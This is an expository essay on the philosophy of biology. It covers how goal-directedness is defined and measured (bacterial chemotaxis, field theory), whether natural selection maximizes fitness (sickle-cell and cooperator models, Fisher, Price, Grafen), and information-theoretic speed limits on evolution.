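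Tugby explores the idea that goal-directedness is a power, a real property directed at a certain result even if that result never occurs. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and the salmon could have a power to reach its stream even if it never arrives. This allows for failure, although Tugby admits that it may not cover impossible goals. On this view there is a fact about which power the cat has, but an observer who wants to know whether it is after a mouse or cream would still have to infer that from the cat's behaviour or from what is inside it.

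Okasha describes a more practical test, proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the action is a habit, but if it stops, the action depended on the rat still wanting the food. Dickinson also requires the animal to learn when a different action starts to produce the reward, and he argues that rats meet both criteria. Okasha finds the second too strict.

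Such tests matter because behaviour can be misleading. *Portia* spiders take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to study the route beforehand. Someone watching would probably conclude that the spider had a plan, but experiments show that it follows a simple rule based on whether horizontal lines are in view.

### What a behaviour aims at and what it is good for

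A behaviour's goal, even when we can identify it, may not be what makes the behaviour useful, which philosophers usually call its function. On the standard evolutionary account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Any kind of trait can have a function, but only processes and behaviour can have goals. Okasha notes that a stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is.

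In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright distinguished the goal of a behavior from its function, using the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. He said the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them fairly constant, which an experimenter can show with artificial lamps, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen varies with sunlight. Okasha replies that light is the main cue, but the benefit is probably something other than oxygen that goes with light, most likely avoiding predators. The distinction still holds, because plankton under a lamp would follow the light even when doing so gave them no protection.

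Wright also thought that a function could be a later consequence of reaching the goal. Okasha is less sure. If reaching the goal leads to a benefit that helps the animal survive and reproduce, then reaching the goal helps it do so too, and calling only one of them the behaviour's function is partly a matter of convention. Goal and function are more clearly distinct when they are merely correlated, because an experimenter can then produce one without the other.

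The bacteria that Lee and McShea studied swam up a gradient of MeAsp, a chemical that attracts *E. coli* but does not nourish it. Climbing toward such chemicals presumably evolved because it led cells to food, but these cells climbed even though there was no food to reach. If their movement has a goal, the goal is therefore a higher concentration of the attractant, and finding food is at most the movement's function. The outcome that selection favoured can thus differ from the one the mechanism steers toward, which matters when identifying what a system optimizes.

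### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea set aside the search for a definition. They instead tried to measure persistence and plasticity in systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They define persistence as

P = (G/N − R) ÷ (1 − R),

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the share of moves that would do so by chance. P is 0 for random movement and 1 if every move is toward the goal. R is a baseline, so this measure borrows something from the target account.

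For plasticity they could not simply ask whether a system arrives from many starting points. A random walker on a line or a flat grid with no boundaries will eventually reach any given point, so arriving proves little. Lee and McShea ask how much longer the path becomes as the starting distance increases:

Q = 1 ÷ S,

where S is the slope of a line fitted to path length against starting distance. A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1.

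The bacteria swam in a narrow channel with a high concentration of MeAsp at one end and none at the other. Lee and McShea used recordings from another laboratory and looked only at movement along the channel, checking each cell's position every half second. They divided the channel into bands. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) were toward the higher concentration. Chance would give 50%, so persistence was about 0.045. Persistence was between 0.03 and 0.05 in most bands, but about −0.01 and 0.16 in the two end bands, which Lee and McShea attribute to a bias in which recordings they could use.

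To measure plasticity, they drew a goal line across the channel an arbitrary 300 units from the high-concentration end, then repeated the calculation with the line at 100 units.

In the other experiment, a person moved one finger along a grid on a metal plate to find a hidden heat source. The grid measured 17 by 9 units of about 2.5 centimetres, and the person started from the centre in each of 40 runs. On average, they began to feel the heat 3.9 units away. Between 3 and 4 units from the source, 85 of 120 moves (71%) were toward it, compared with about 44% expected by chance, so persistence there was 0.48.

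| System | Persistence | Slope | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, goal line at 300 | About 0.03 just beyond the line | 1.401 | 0.714 |
| *E. coli*, goal line at 100 | About 0.03 just beyond the line | 1.994 | 0.502 |
| Person searching for heat | 0.39 to 0.48 within 4 units, 0.09 to 0.26 from 4 to 12 | 5.673 | 0.176 |

A persistence of 0.04 is a small bias, but it adds up over many moves. Suppose, as a simplification, that moves are independent and equally long. At 52% good moves, 100 moves produce a net gain of about 4 steps, while chance typically shifts the total by about 10 steps either way. After 10,000 moves, the gain is about 400 steps and the typical chance shift is only about 100. Someone watching one cell for a minute would therefore see almost no sign of the drift, but would see it clearly after an hour or two.

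Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components, because the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity while the person had the reverse. The results support the claim about degrees; for example, the person's persistence was much higher where they could feel the heat.

The evidence for independence is weaker. The paper itself says that one can't meaningfully compare a bacterium in a channel with a person at a hot plate, because the tasks are so different. It also measures the person's starting distance in a straight line but the path in steps along the grid. A source 3 units across and 4 up is 5 units away but takes at least 7 steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher would have scored below 1.

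The bacterial figures for persistence and plasticity are also hard to reconcile. If a walker takes equal steps along a line and steps toward the goal with a fixed probability p, its average path from distance d is d ÷ (2p − 1) steps. The slope of average path length against starting distance is then 1 ÷ (2p − 1), and plasticity is 2p − 1. When R is one half, persistence is also 2p − 1, so the two measures are equal for this walker. At a persistence of 0.04, the average path would be 25 times the starting distance, but the measured slopes were between 1.4 and 2.

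Part of the gap may come from using medians, because very long paths affect medians less than averages. But Lee and McShea also counted only cells that reached the line while the camera was following them, which favours short, direct paths. They acknowledge this selection and see no reason to think it biased the slope, but the simple walker suggests that it did.

In principle, a process can still score high on one measure and low on the other. In the authors' thought experiment, one person works toward a goal in tiny zigzags, nearly all of which bring him slightly closer, so he is persistent but not plastic. Another drifts about and occasionally makes a long dash straight at the goal, which makes him plastic but not persistent. This is possible because the persistence formula counts moves regardless of their length.

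Lee and McShea don't offer the measures as a test for goals. They set no minimum score, and anyone using the formulas must already know where the goal is. Nobody disturbed the cells or the finger during the experiments, so "persistence" here means a tendency to move toward the goal from wherever the system is.

### Guidance from outside the organism

If the bacterium does not store the food's location, something else must direct it. Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock argue that the gradient does. Their field theory, developed in *An externalist teleology* (2021), holds that a goal-directed thing is guided by a larger physical structure, or field, that it moves within. This explains the bacterium's persistence, since the gradient redirects it wherever it wanders within the field, and its plasticity, since it can start from anywhere in the field.

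The theory separates guidance from mechanism. A homing torpedo needs its electronics, but they contain no information about where the target ship is. The torpedo gets that information from the sound spreading out from the ship. A young sunflower's genes and growth mechanisms turn it, but in a greenhouse with a fixed light it stops following the sun's path from east to west. Dung beetles use the Milky Way to roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line. The beetles lost their way when experimenters put small shields on their heads to block their view of the sky.

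In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) require only that the field be outside the thing it guides, so it can be inside an organism. In an embryo, for example, chemical gradients spanning many cells guide the cells within them. They also cite the biologist Michael Levin's experiments on flatworms. If someone cuts off a flatworm's head and tail and alters the electrical state of what remains, it can grow back with a head at each end. After further cuts it grows two heads again, although its genes haven't changed.

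Babcock and McShea accept that their theory counts the marble in the bowl as goal-directed, with gravity as its field. The theory also counts some evolutionary trends, with the environment as the field. They answer the objection that including the marble makes the theory too broad by saying that goal-directedness comes in degrees and the marble has very little of it. McShea and Babcock propose that the degree depends on how many levels of structure are nested inside one another and how many such systems run side by side. The marble has no relevant inner structure, the bacterium has a little, and the dung beetle has a great deal. This ordering is reasonable, but it ranks the three by complexity, and a complicated machine isn't necessarily directed at anything.

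Field theory explains where the bacterium's information comes from, but not why the bacterium swims up the gradient rather than down it. Babcock and McShea describe caribou that migrate away from dense swarms of mosquitoes, and they treat the mosquito population as a field. A bird that eats mosquitoes would benefit from flying toward the swarms in the same field. Likewise, the Milky Way helps a beetle keep a straight line but doesn't determine that the line should lead away from the dung. Something in the organism determines which parts of the field count as better. In the bacterium, that is the link between its receptors and its tumbling. Field theory therefore doesn't settle whether the bacterium has a stored objective.

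### Are goals found or projected?

Most participants in this debate assumed they already knew which processes have goals and only needed a definition to match. Okasha questions this assumption. People may instead be projecting goals onto nature, grouping together processes that merely remind them of someone trying to do something.

He gives three reasons for doubt. First, biologists rarely use the term. A search of articles published between 1900 and 2021 found 14,105 with "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords, and only 198 of those were in biology journals. Second, the processes called goal-directed have little in common. Knowing how a salamander regrows a leg tells us nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. Third, psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, and this habit may affect scientists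 and philosophers too.

McShea and Babcock would dispute the claim that these processes share little, since they think nearly all of them involve something moving inside a larger field. This gives researchers a useful rule, which is to look for the field whenever an animal seems to know where it is going. But a shared field would not satisfy Okasha, who thinks goal-directed processes form a real category only if they share something in their internal mechanisms. The best candidate, in his view, is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the process. The system compares the represented goal with its actual state, then acts to change its actual state.

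A thermostat compares the temperature of the room with the one set on its dial, which is roughly a representation of its goal. The bacterium compares the present concentration with an earlier one, and neither is a goal. If Okasha's candidate is right, there is more reason to say that a thermostat has a goal than that a bacterium swimming toward food does, even though the bacterium is one of the examples Mayr and McShea wanted to explain. Someone who finds this unacceptable could look for a representation in the bacterium's genes, since some philosophers hold that genes represent the traits they help to produce. Okasha regards that idea as more controversial than the claim that brains represent the world.

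## The sickle-cell gene and whether selection maximizes fitness

Biologists who study animal behaviour often assume that natural selection maximizes fitness, meaning reproductive success. They work out which behaviour would leave an animal with the most descendants, and predict that it will behave that way. Population geneticists, who calculate how genes spread, mostly doubt that anyone can justify this assumption. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), the philosopher Jonathan Birch examines whether the two fields can agree. He first distinguishes four meanings of "selection maximizes fitness".

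### Four claims in one phrase

The phrase can refer to the mean fitness of a population or to the fitness of each organism in it. It can also refer to where a population settles or to the direction in which it moves before settling. Birch combines these distinctions as follows:

| | Where a population settles | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably moves a population towards higher mean fitness |
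| Individual fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the phenotype that maximizes its own fitness | Selection reliably moves a population towards a point where every organism has that phenotype |

A population is at equilibrium when its gene frequencies have stopped changing. A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour, and the claims about individuals compare only biologically feasible phenotypes. The least familiar claim, in the bottom right corner, is Birch's statement that if a population is not at equilibrium, selection "will reliably drive it in the direction of a point at which all organisms" have their best feasible phenotype, "even if other factors prevent the population from reaching this point".

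None of these claims implies any of the others. For example, selection might always raise mean fitness while a population is changing, but the population might stop changing before mean fitness reaches its maximum.

### A gene that settles at the peak

In 1932, the geneticist Sewall Wright compared evolution to movement across a landscape. In the version that textbooks now use, each position on the landscape is a set of gene frequencies, and its height is the population's mean fitness. Selection moves the population uphill to the nearest peak, where it may be stuck even if there is a higher peak across a valley. This picture combines both claims about mean fitness.

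It is accurate in a simple case. Suppose a gene has two variants, or alleles, and one of them has frequency p. If w̄ is mean fitness, the change in p over one generation is

Δp = [p(1 − p) ÷ 2w̄] × dw̄/dp.

Bourrat (2020) derives this formula, known as Wright's formula, in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*. The last term is the slope of the landscape. The part in square brackets is positive as long as both alleles are present, so p always moves uphill. The formula assumes that mating is random, selection acts only on survival, and the fitness of each combination of alleles stays constant.

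The standard model of the sickle-cell gene meets these conditions. People with two copies of the sickle allele have sickle-cell anaemia, while people with one copy are resistant to malaria. Suppose that in a region with a lot of malaria, fitness is 0.8 for people with no copy, 1 for people with one copy and 0.2 for people with two. (These numbers are only illustrative.) If the sickle allele has frequency q, then

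w̄ = 0.8(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q) + 0.2q² = 0.8 + 0.4q − q².

Mean fitness is highest, at 0.84, when q is 0.2, and the sickle allele also settles at that frequency. When the allele is rarer, most of its copies are in people who have only one, so it spreads. When it is more common, too many copies are in people who have two, so it declines. If q starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.4 and then 0.34 in the next two generations, while mean fitness rises from 0.75 to 0.80 and then 0.82. Both claims about mean fitness hold here.

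Both claims about individuals fail. At the equilibrium, 64% of people have no copy, 32% have one and 4% have two, so 68% are less fit than carriers of one copy. Selection can't make everyone a carrier, because on average a quarter of the children of two carriers have no copy and a quarter have two. When q starts at 0.5 under random mating, selection even reduces the share of carriers from 50% to 32% while mean fitness rises.

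### When everyone does their best and the average falls

In other cases, mean fitness falls while each individual does the best it can. Suppose a population consists of cooperators and defectors, and offspring have the same strategy as their parents. Everyone starts with a fitness of 2. Each cooperator pays a cost of 1 to produce a benefit of 3, which is spread evenly over the whole population. If p is the share of cooperators, then

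cooperator's fitness = 1 + 3p,
defector's fitness = 2 + 3p,
mean fitness = 2 + 2p.

This example contradicts both claims about mean fitness. Defectors' fitness is always 1 higher than cooperators', so they take over, and mean fitness falls from 4, when everyone cooperates, to 2, when nobody does. A population of cooperators has the highest possible mean fitness but is not stable, because a single defector in it has a fitness of about 5. A population of defectors is stable, even though its mean fitness is the lowest possible.

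The claims about individuals hold if "maximizes its own fitness" means doing the best it can given what everyone else does. When everyone defects, an individual that switched to cooperating would lower its fitness from 2 to 1. Game theorists call this state a Nash equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

| Claim | Sickle-cell gene | Cooperators and defectors |
|---|---|---|
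| Mean fitness is highest where a population settles | Holds | Fails |
| Selection raises mean fitness | Holds | Fails |
| A population settles where each organism does its best | Fails | Holds, given what the others do |
| Selection moves a population towards that point | Fails | Holds, given what the others do |

None of the four claims holds in both cases. In *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte (2014) treat maximizing individual fitness and maximizing mean fitness as separate topics for a similar reason. They note that mean fitness can also be at its highest when some individuals are not maximizing their own fitness.

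The cooperators' fitness changes because it depends on how common each type is. This kind of selection, called frequency-dependent selection, is widespread, so the example is not contrived. Bourrat cites the biologist John Maynard Smith, who expected to find such selection in disease, predation, competition for resources and variable behaviour.

Maynard Smith's Hawk-Dove game is a standard example. Animals meet in pairs to contest a resource worth V. Two doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight and get (V − C) ÷ 2 each, where C is the harm done by the fight. If V is 2 and C is 4, each dove in a population of doves gets an average of 1 per contest. If hawks appear, they spread until they make up half the population, and hawks and doves then each average only 0.5.

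Frequency dependence can also lead a population to a point where its fitness is at a minimum. Suppose most birds in a population eat medium-sized seeds. Birds that prefer slightly larger or smaller seeds have less competition, so the most common type is the least fit. Birch describes models in which a population moves to such a point, which would be a valley on Wright's landscape, and then splits into groups that evolve in different directions.

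### Two genes at once

Mean fitness can fall even when the fitness of every genotype is constant, if selection acts on more than one gene. In 1964, P. A. P. Moran proved three results about a standard model with two genes, which Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists:

- Mean fitness does not depend only on allele frequencies.
- The states in which a population stops changing do not, in general, correspond to peaks or other level points of mean fitness.
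- Mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

A model simpler than Moran's illustrates the first and last of these. Suppose each organism has one copy of each of two genes, the first either A or a and the second either B or b. AB and ab organisms have a fitness of 1, while the mismatched combinations, Ab and aB, have a fitness of 0.5. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1. If mating is random and the two genes are inherited independently, a quarter of the next generation is mismatched, and mean fitness falls to 0.875. It then falls to about 0.84 and 0.83 in the following two generations.

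All four alleles keep a frequency of one half throughout, so a single position on Wright's landscape has several different heights. Selection removes some of the mismatched organisms in each generation, but mating produces more. In this example, the fall in mean fitness is temporary unless the population stays exactly balanced. Once AB becomes slightly more common than ab, or the reverse, the more common combination eventually takes over and mean fitness returns to 1. Moran's result about where populations stop is a stronger objection to Wright's picture, because it means some populations settle away from a peak.

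Selection in sexual populations always works through organisms whose offspring get new combinations of genes, so it is hard to blame the fall in fitness on the reshuffling of genes rather than on selection. Birch explains that whether selection favours an allele depends on how fit its present bearers are, not on how fit their offspring will be once the allele is combined with other genes.

Another property of a population may change steadily even when mean fitness does not. Hastings (1987), in *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models*, studied a class of two-gene models in which an intermediate phenotype is the fittest. The average phenotype always moved closer to the best one, but mean fitness did not always rise, because it also depends on how much individuals vary. If the average height in a population moves towards the best height while more people become very tall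 or very short, mean fitness can fall. A population may therefore reliably approach a target that mean fitness describes poorly.

### Fisher's theorem and the change it leaves out

R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930) seems to rule all of this out. On the old reading, mean fitness increases at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variation that can be explained by adding up a separate effect for each allele. A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness could never fall.

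Fisher probably did not believe that selection always raises mean fitness, since in 1941 he constructed his own example of a population whose mean fitness falls. But he also compared his fundamental theorem of natural selection to the second law of thermodynamics, so he doesn't seem to have thought of it as a rough rule with exceptions. In 1972, George Price proposed a reading on which the theorem is exactly true but concerns only part of the change in mean fitness.

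To calculate this partial change, one first finds the average effect of each allele, which is roughly how much fitness would change, on average, if a random individual had one more copy of it. One then lets the frequencies of the alleles change as they actually do, but keeps their average effects at the old values. For a population with separate generations, Birch gives the result as

partial change = 2 Σ (P′ᵢ − Pᵢ)βᵢ = σ²_A ÷ w̄,

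where allele i has an average effect βᵢ and its frequency changes from Pᵢ to P′ᵢ, and σ²_A is the additive genetic variance in fitness.

In the sickle-cell example, q falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in one generation. When q is 0.5, replacing a normal allele with a sickle allele raises fitness by 0.2 in half of cases and lowers it by 0.8 in the other half, for an average loss of 0.3. The partial change is therefore 2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.06. But mean fitness rises by only 0.05, from 0.75 to 0.80, because the sickle allele does less harm as it becomes rarer. When q is 0.4, the average loss is 0.2.

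The difference is much larger for the cooperators. Suppose they start as half of the population. Their fitness is 2.5 and the mean is 3, so their share in the next generation is 0.5 × 2.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.417. A defector's fitness is 1 higher than a cooperator's, so the shift towards defectors gives a partial change of about +0.083. But everyone loses 0.25 because there are fewer cooperators to benefit from. Mean fitness therefore falls by about 0.167, even though the partial change is positive, as the theorem requires.

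Price's reading would still support the claim that selection raises mean fitness if the partial change were the whole effect of selection. Birch reports that some theorists, including Alan Grafen, treat it this way. Birch disagrees because selection itself often alters the average effects. In the example above, selection makes the cooperators rarer, so the loss of 0.25 is as much an effect of selection as the gain of 0.083.

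Samir Okasha suggested in 2008 that the partial change is the effect of selection in a constant environment. This requires an allele's environment to include the other alleles it might be paired with, so the sickle allele's environment changes whenever its own frequency does. Birch replies that selection can't act in such a constant environment, because selection changes that environment. The claim then means only that selection raises mean fitness when average effects stay constant, which nobody disputed.

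The theorem is still useful. Okasha and Paternotte credit it with identifying constant average effects as the condition for mean fitness to increase. The geneticist Warren Ewens describes the partial change as the part of the change one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

Bourrat tries to restore the connection between selection and rising mean fitness by imagining a global population made up of very many local ones, which rarely exchange members. An allele's effect within one local population depends on the other alleles there, but its average effect across all of them includes nearly every combination of alleles. Local populations also affect one another only slowly. Bourrat argues that, over a short enough period, these global averages are nearly constant, so selection raises mean fitness in the global population.

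Bourrat's argument works only if the mix of local populations stays roughly the same, as it does when changes in different places cancel out. If defectors are spreading in every local population at once, averaging does not remove the trend. For example, if every population starts with 99% cooperators and changes in the same way, global mean fitness also falls from nearly 4 towards 2.

### Hammerstein's streetcar

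Another way to defend maximization is to consider evolution over a longer period. In 1996, Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The temporary stops depend on the details of how organisms inherit a trait. At the final stop, no mutation that is likely to appear can spread, and Hammerstein argued that this stop is a Nash equilibrium.

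On this view, the sickle-cell equilibrium is temporary. Suppose a mutation produces a new allele that protects against malaria without causing anaemia, so that anyone with at least one copy has a fitness of 1. Mean fitness at the old equilibrium is 0.84, so the new allele at first becomes about 19% more common each generation. It keeps spreading until everyone has a fitness of 1.

Hammerstein's argument therefore supports the claim that populations settle where each organism does its best, if "settle" refers to the final stop. It doesn't support the claim that they settle where mean fitness is highest, because a population of defectors is also at a Nash equilibrium.

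It also doesn't guarantee that a population will reach the final stop. The right mutation has to occur, and the conditions that favour it have to last long enough for it to spread. If people eliminated malaria first, the new allele would lose its advantage. Birch adds in the companion article *Fitness maximization* that the argument relies on mutation to remove genetic obstacles, so it doesn't show that selection alone tends to maximize fitness.

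### Grafen's links

In his Formal Darwinism project, Alan Grafen tries to connect selection with individual maximization without relying on mutation. He wants to justify ecologists' practice of treating organisms as if they were agents maximizing their fitness.

Grafen represents selection by a version of an equation that Price published in 1970:

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) ÷ w̄.

Here w is an individual's number of offspring, and p is any number that offspring inherit by averaging their parents' contributions, such as the frequency of an allele in each individual. The equation means that average p rises when individuals with a high p have more offspring. When cooperators make up half the population, the covariance between cooperating and fitness is −0.25 and mean fitness is 3, so their share falls by 0.083, as before.

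He represents maximization by an optimization programme, which consists of a set of possible phenotypes and a quantity to maximize. To connect selection with maximization, he uses two further concepts. There is *scope for selection* if some possible p would change on average in the next generation, even if it doesn't correspond to any gene that exists. There is *potential for positive selection* if selection would favour some phenotype in the set if it were present. Grafen then proves four links:

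- If every individual has the best phenotype, there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the best, there is potential for positive selection but no scope for selection.
- If individuals differ in fitness, there is scope for selection, and the change in the frequency of each gene equals its covariance with relative fitness.
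- If there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection, every individual has the best phenotype.

All four links hold for the sickle-cell gene, even though the population doesn't settle where every organism does its best. The links therefore don't imply that populations settle at such a point, despite looking very much like that claim. Birch explains that this is possible because Grafen's concepts don't match what geneticists mean by a stable equilibrium.

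At the sickle-cell equilibrium, gene frequencies have stopped changing, but there is still scope for selection because a gene that gave resistance without anaemia would spread. Under Grafen's definition, it doesn't matter that no such gene exists. Conversely, in a population where everyone has exactly one copy of the sickle allele, there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection, because everyone already has the best phenotype. But in the next generation, a quarter of people have no copy and a quarter have two, so mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.75 and selection begins to act against the sickle allele.

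Grafen discussed such cases and admitted that the way his links hold in them seems to involve "an element of evasion". He argues that they are exceptional, and that we should generally expect "something close to fitness maximization". Okasha and Paternotte reply that interactions between genes are common, and that the links would hold even in a world where genetic constraints prevented maximization nearly everywhere. The links are therefore not evidence that the exceptions are rare, though the success of ecologists' predictions is evidence of this if they usually succeed.

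Grafen also suggested that ecologists might need the links to hold substantively, rather than trivially because their "if" part is false. This requirement doesn't separate ordinary cases from exceptional ones. In any population, either everyone has the best phenotype, everyone falls equally short of it, or individuals differ, so exactly one of the first three links holds substantively.

Grafen's original proof assumed that individuals don't affect each other's fitness. He later extended it to social behaviour by replacing individual fitness with inclusive fitness, which includes an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, but the extension still excluded frequency-dependent selection. Andy Gardner and John Welch have since proposed treating the present mix of phenotypes as part of the environment that all individuals share. Under their proposal, defecting is the best strategy in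 our example whatever the proportion of cooperators.

In other cases, though, the best phenotype changes as the mix of types in the population changes. When types beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each type spreads in turn and the population never gets closer to a lasting best phenotype. Grafen's links are still true at every step. In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar doubts that anything closely related to fitness is at a maximum under frequency-dependent selection.

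In a reply to his critics, *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), Grafen admits that he somewhat oversold the project, particularly on whether it covers all design in organisms. Birch later interpreted Grafen more sympathetically than he had at first. Like Hammerstein, Grafen may be using a special concept of equilibrium that excludes populations in which some organisms fall short of the best. Under that concept, every organism does its best at equilibrium. But it remains unclear whether selection tends to take populations to such equilibria, which is what an ecologist needs to know.

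The links may also help define fitness. Okasha and Paternotte suggest treating them as conditions that any good concept of fitness must meet. They show that the link about individuals who differ alone determines the quantity being maximized, except for an added constant.

### Looking for maximization trait by trait

Birch concludes that it may be a mistake to look for a universal law that selection maximizes fitness. He proposes looking for the conditions under which it does, then checking whether they held while a particular trait was evolving.

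The critics' results show that selection maximizes fitness only under special conditions. Yet biologists know of traits that come close to maximizing fitness among the feasible alternatives. One explanation is that the special conditions held, at least approximately, while those traits evolved. Biologists can therefore use each such trait to form hypotheses about how the ancestors of the organisms that have it mated, inherited the trait and affected each other's reproduction, and then test those hypotheses separately.

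Theorists could begin with an optimization problem, such as how long an animal should search for food in one place before moving on. They could then calculate how much mutation selection would need to solve it, which mating patterns would prevent it from doing so, and how flexible the underlying genetics would have to be. Grafen has written that predicting when organisms will be optimal would require further assumptions about how populations change over time.

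Ecologists rarely know the genetics of the behaviour they study, so they usually rely on what Grafen calls the phenotypic gambit, a bet that they can explain a trait without knowing which genes produce it or how those genes interact. Birch doesn't object to using this bet to generate hypotheses, and thinks it has produced many credible ones. But he doesn't think a successful optimality model gives us knowledge of how a trait evolved until somebody has checked that the trait's genetics are compatible with the hypothesis.

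Geneticists can make that check for resistance to malaria. In the sickle-cell model, the fittest people in a malarial region are resistant and free of anaemia, but they make up only 32% of the population. Someone who knew only which people were fittest would predict that selection had made nearly everyone like them.

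## Natural selection as an optimizer without a stored objective

Natural selection produces eyes and wings, yet nobody gave it an objective and no part of nature stores one. This is a more basic problem for calling it an optimizer than its frequent failure to maximize fitness, which the sickle-cell gene illustrates. Such failures don't settle the question, because strong chess players also lose games and a rolling ball can stop in a hollow halfway down a hill.

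### Whose ranking?

The target account needs a ranking of outcomes, and for natural selection an observer has to supply it. Ranking by reproductive success can make the account empty. If "fit" only means "left many descendants", then whichever organisms left many descendants were the target, just as any sequence of coin flips is a target for someone who ranks it first afterwards. To avoid this, the observer has to decide what counts as doing well before looking at which organisms reproduced. For example, the observer can rank eyes by how much detail they resolve, or desert plants by how little water they lose. A good eye or a cactus is then a very small target compared with what mutation would produce without selection.

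Such rankings depend on the environment, since a cactus would do badly in a bog. If the environment changes slowly, we can treat the ranking as fixed for a while. This is harder when the environment includes the evolving organisms. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take territory from blue ones, yellow males sneak into orange males' territory to mate with the females there, and blue males guard their mates too closely for yellow ones to succeed. Each colour spreads when the colour it beats is common, so the population cycles through the three colours.

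The forum post *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes referred to as "optimisers"* compares this cycle to a "lazy river", a theme-park ride in which pumps push water around a level loop. The lizard populations, like the gene variants that beat one another in a circle, cannot be ranked so that every step is an improvement.

A commenter on the post replies with the example of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. Its opponent changed as it learned, so the best way to play changed too, although the objective was always checkmate. Similarly, the commenter says, evolution's objective could always be reproductive success while the best way to achieve it varies. This is a good answer to the claim that a changing best strategy rules out an objective. But the definition of checkmate doesn't depend on who is playing, whereas an orange lizard's reproductive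 success depends on how many blue and yellow ones there are. We can rank the three colours within one population at one time, but we still can't rank the successive populations in the cycle.

### How much information selection supplies

Given a ranking, we can ask how small a target selection can hit. Suppose each pair of parents has four children and only the better two survive to breed. Selection discards half of the candidates, which supplies at most one bit. If each pair has 16 children and two survive, selection keeps one in eight, so the limit is three bits. Yudkowsky uses the 16-child example in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*.

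A gene variant carried by one organism in 1,024 spreads to the whole population in ten generations if half of each generation dies and the carriers always survive. The carriers' share doubles each generation, first to 1 in 512, then to 1 in 256. A random member of the original population had a 1 in 1,024 chance of carrying the variant, so selection has gained ten bits, one per generation.

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability of a result by chance, which is how Yudkowsky later defined optimization power. Kimura showed that this information accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better variant replaces a worse one. From an estimate of 0.199 for that loss, he calculated a rate of about 0.29 bits per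 generation (0.199 ÷ ln 2), and estimated that animals had gained around 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. J. B. S. Haldane had shown that the number of deaths needed to establish a variant doesn't depend on how strong selection is, because weak selection kills fewer organisms in each generation but takes more generations. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) credits Kimura with noticing that the loss Haldane calculated is exactly the information gained.

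*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a similar limit that Worden derived in 1995. If each mating pair has an average of N offspring, the long-term gain in information is less than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. Worden measures information by how uniform a population's observable traits are. A population that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit. If blue-eyed individuals survive 20% better and pass on their eye colour, their share takes about 25 generations to reach 99%, so the gain averages about 0.04 bits per generation.

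The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex makes selection much faster. If each genome in a very large population has 10,000 sites, each with a good or bad variant chosen at random, the average genome has 5,000 good variants. In every generation, only the half with the most good variants breeds. If offspring copy a single parent, ten rounds leave the best 1/1,024 of the original genomes, with about 5,170 good variants on average, which is the expected ten bits. If offspring take each site at random from either of two parents, the average after ten rounds is about 5,320. Only about one random genome in 20 billion is that good, which corresponds to 34 bits. Sex achieves more with the same number of deaths because mating combines good variants from different survivors.

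Worden objects that the effects of good variants don't simply add. The Krebs cycle, the series of reactions by which cells get energy from food, requires all of its enzymes, so fitness is at least a product of many factors. Multiplication alone wouldn't change this example, because if each good variant raised fitness by 1%, the same half of the population would still be the better half. His stronger point is that one wrong part can make a complex organ useless, so mixing two good genomes may produce a bad one. He and MacKay also measure different things. In the sexual population, the average number of good variants rises a lot, but the number varies only slightly less between individuals, so by Worden's measure the population gains about a third of a bit on that trait.

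Yudkowsky's experience supports MacKay. Assuming one bit per generation and typical rates of copying error, he calculated that a mammal's genome could hold at most 25 megabytes of meaningful information. When he then simulated a population with sexual reproduction, he got a different result and added a note advising readers not to cite the calculation.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) derive a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Garrabrant's proposal also uses. Here, D measures how far selection moves the probabilities of possible results, such as genotypes, from what they would be without selection. The cost of selection, C, measures how unequal the members of a population are in their chances of reproducing, and is one bit when only the better half breeds. The early limits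 implied that D could not grow faster than C. Hledík and colleagues prove that D can grow by up to kNC per generation, where N is now the population size and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. For an asexual population of 10,000, this limit is 10,000 times higher than the early ones.

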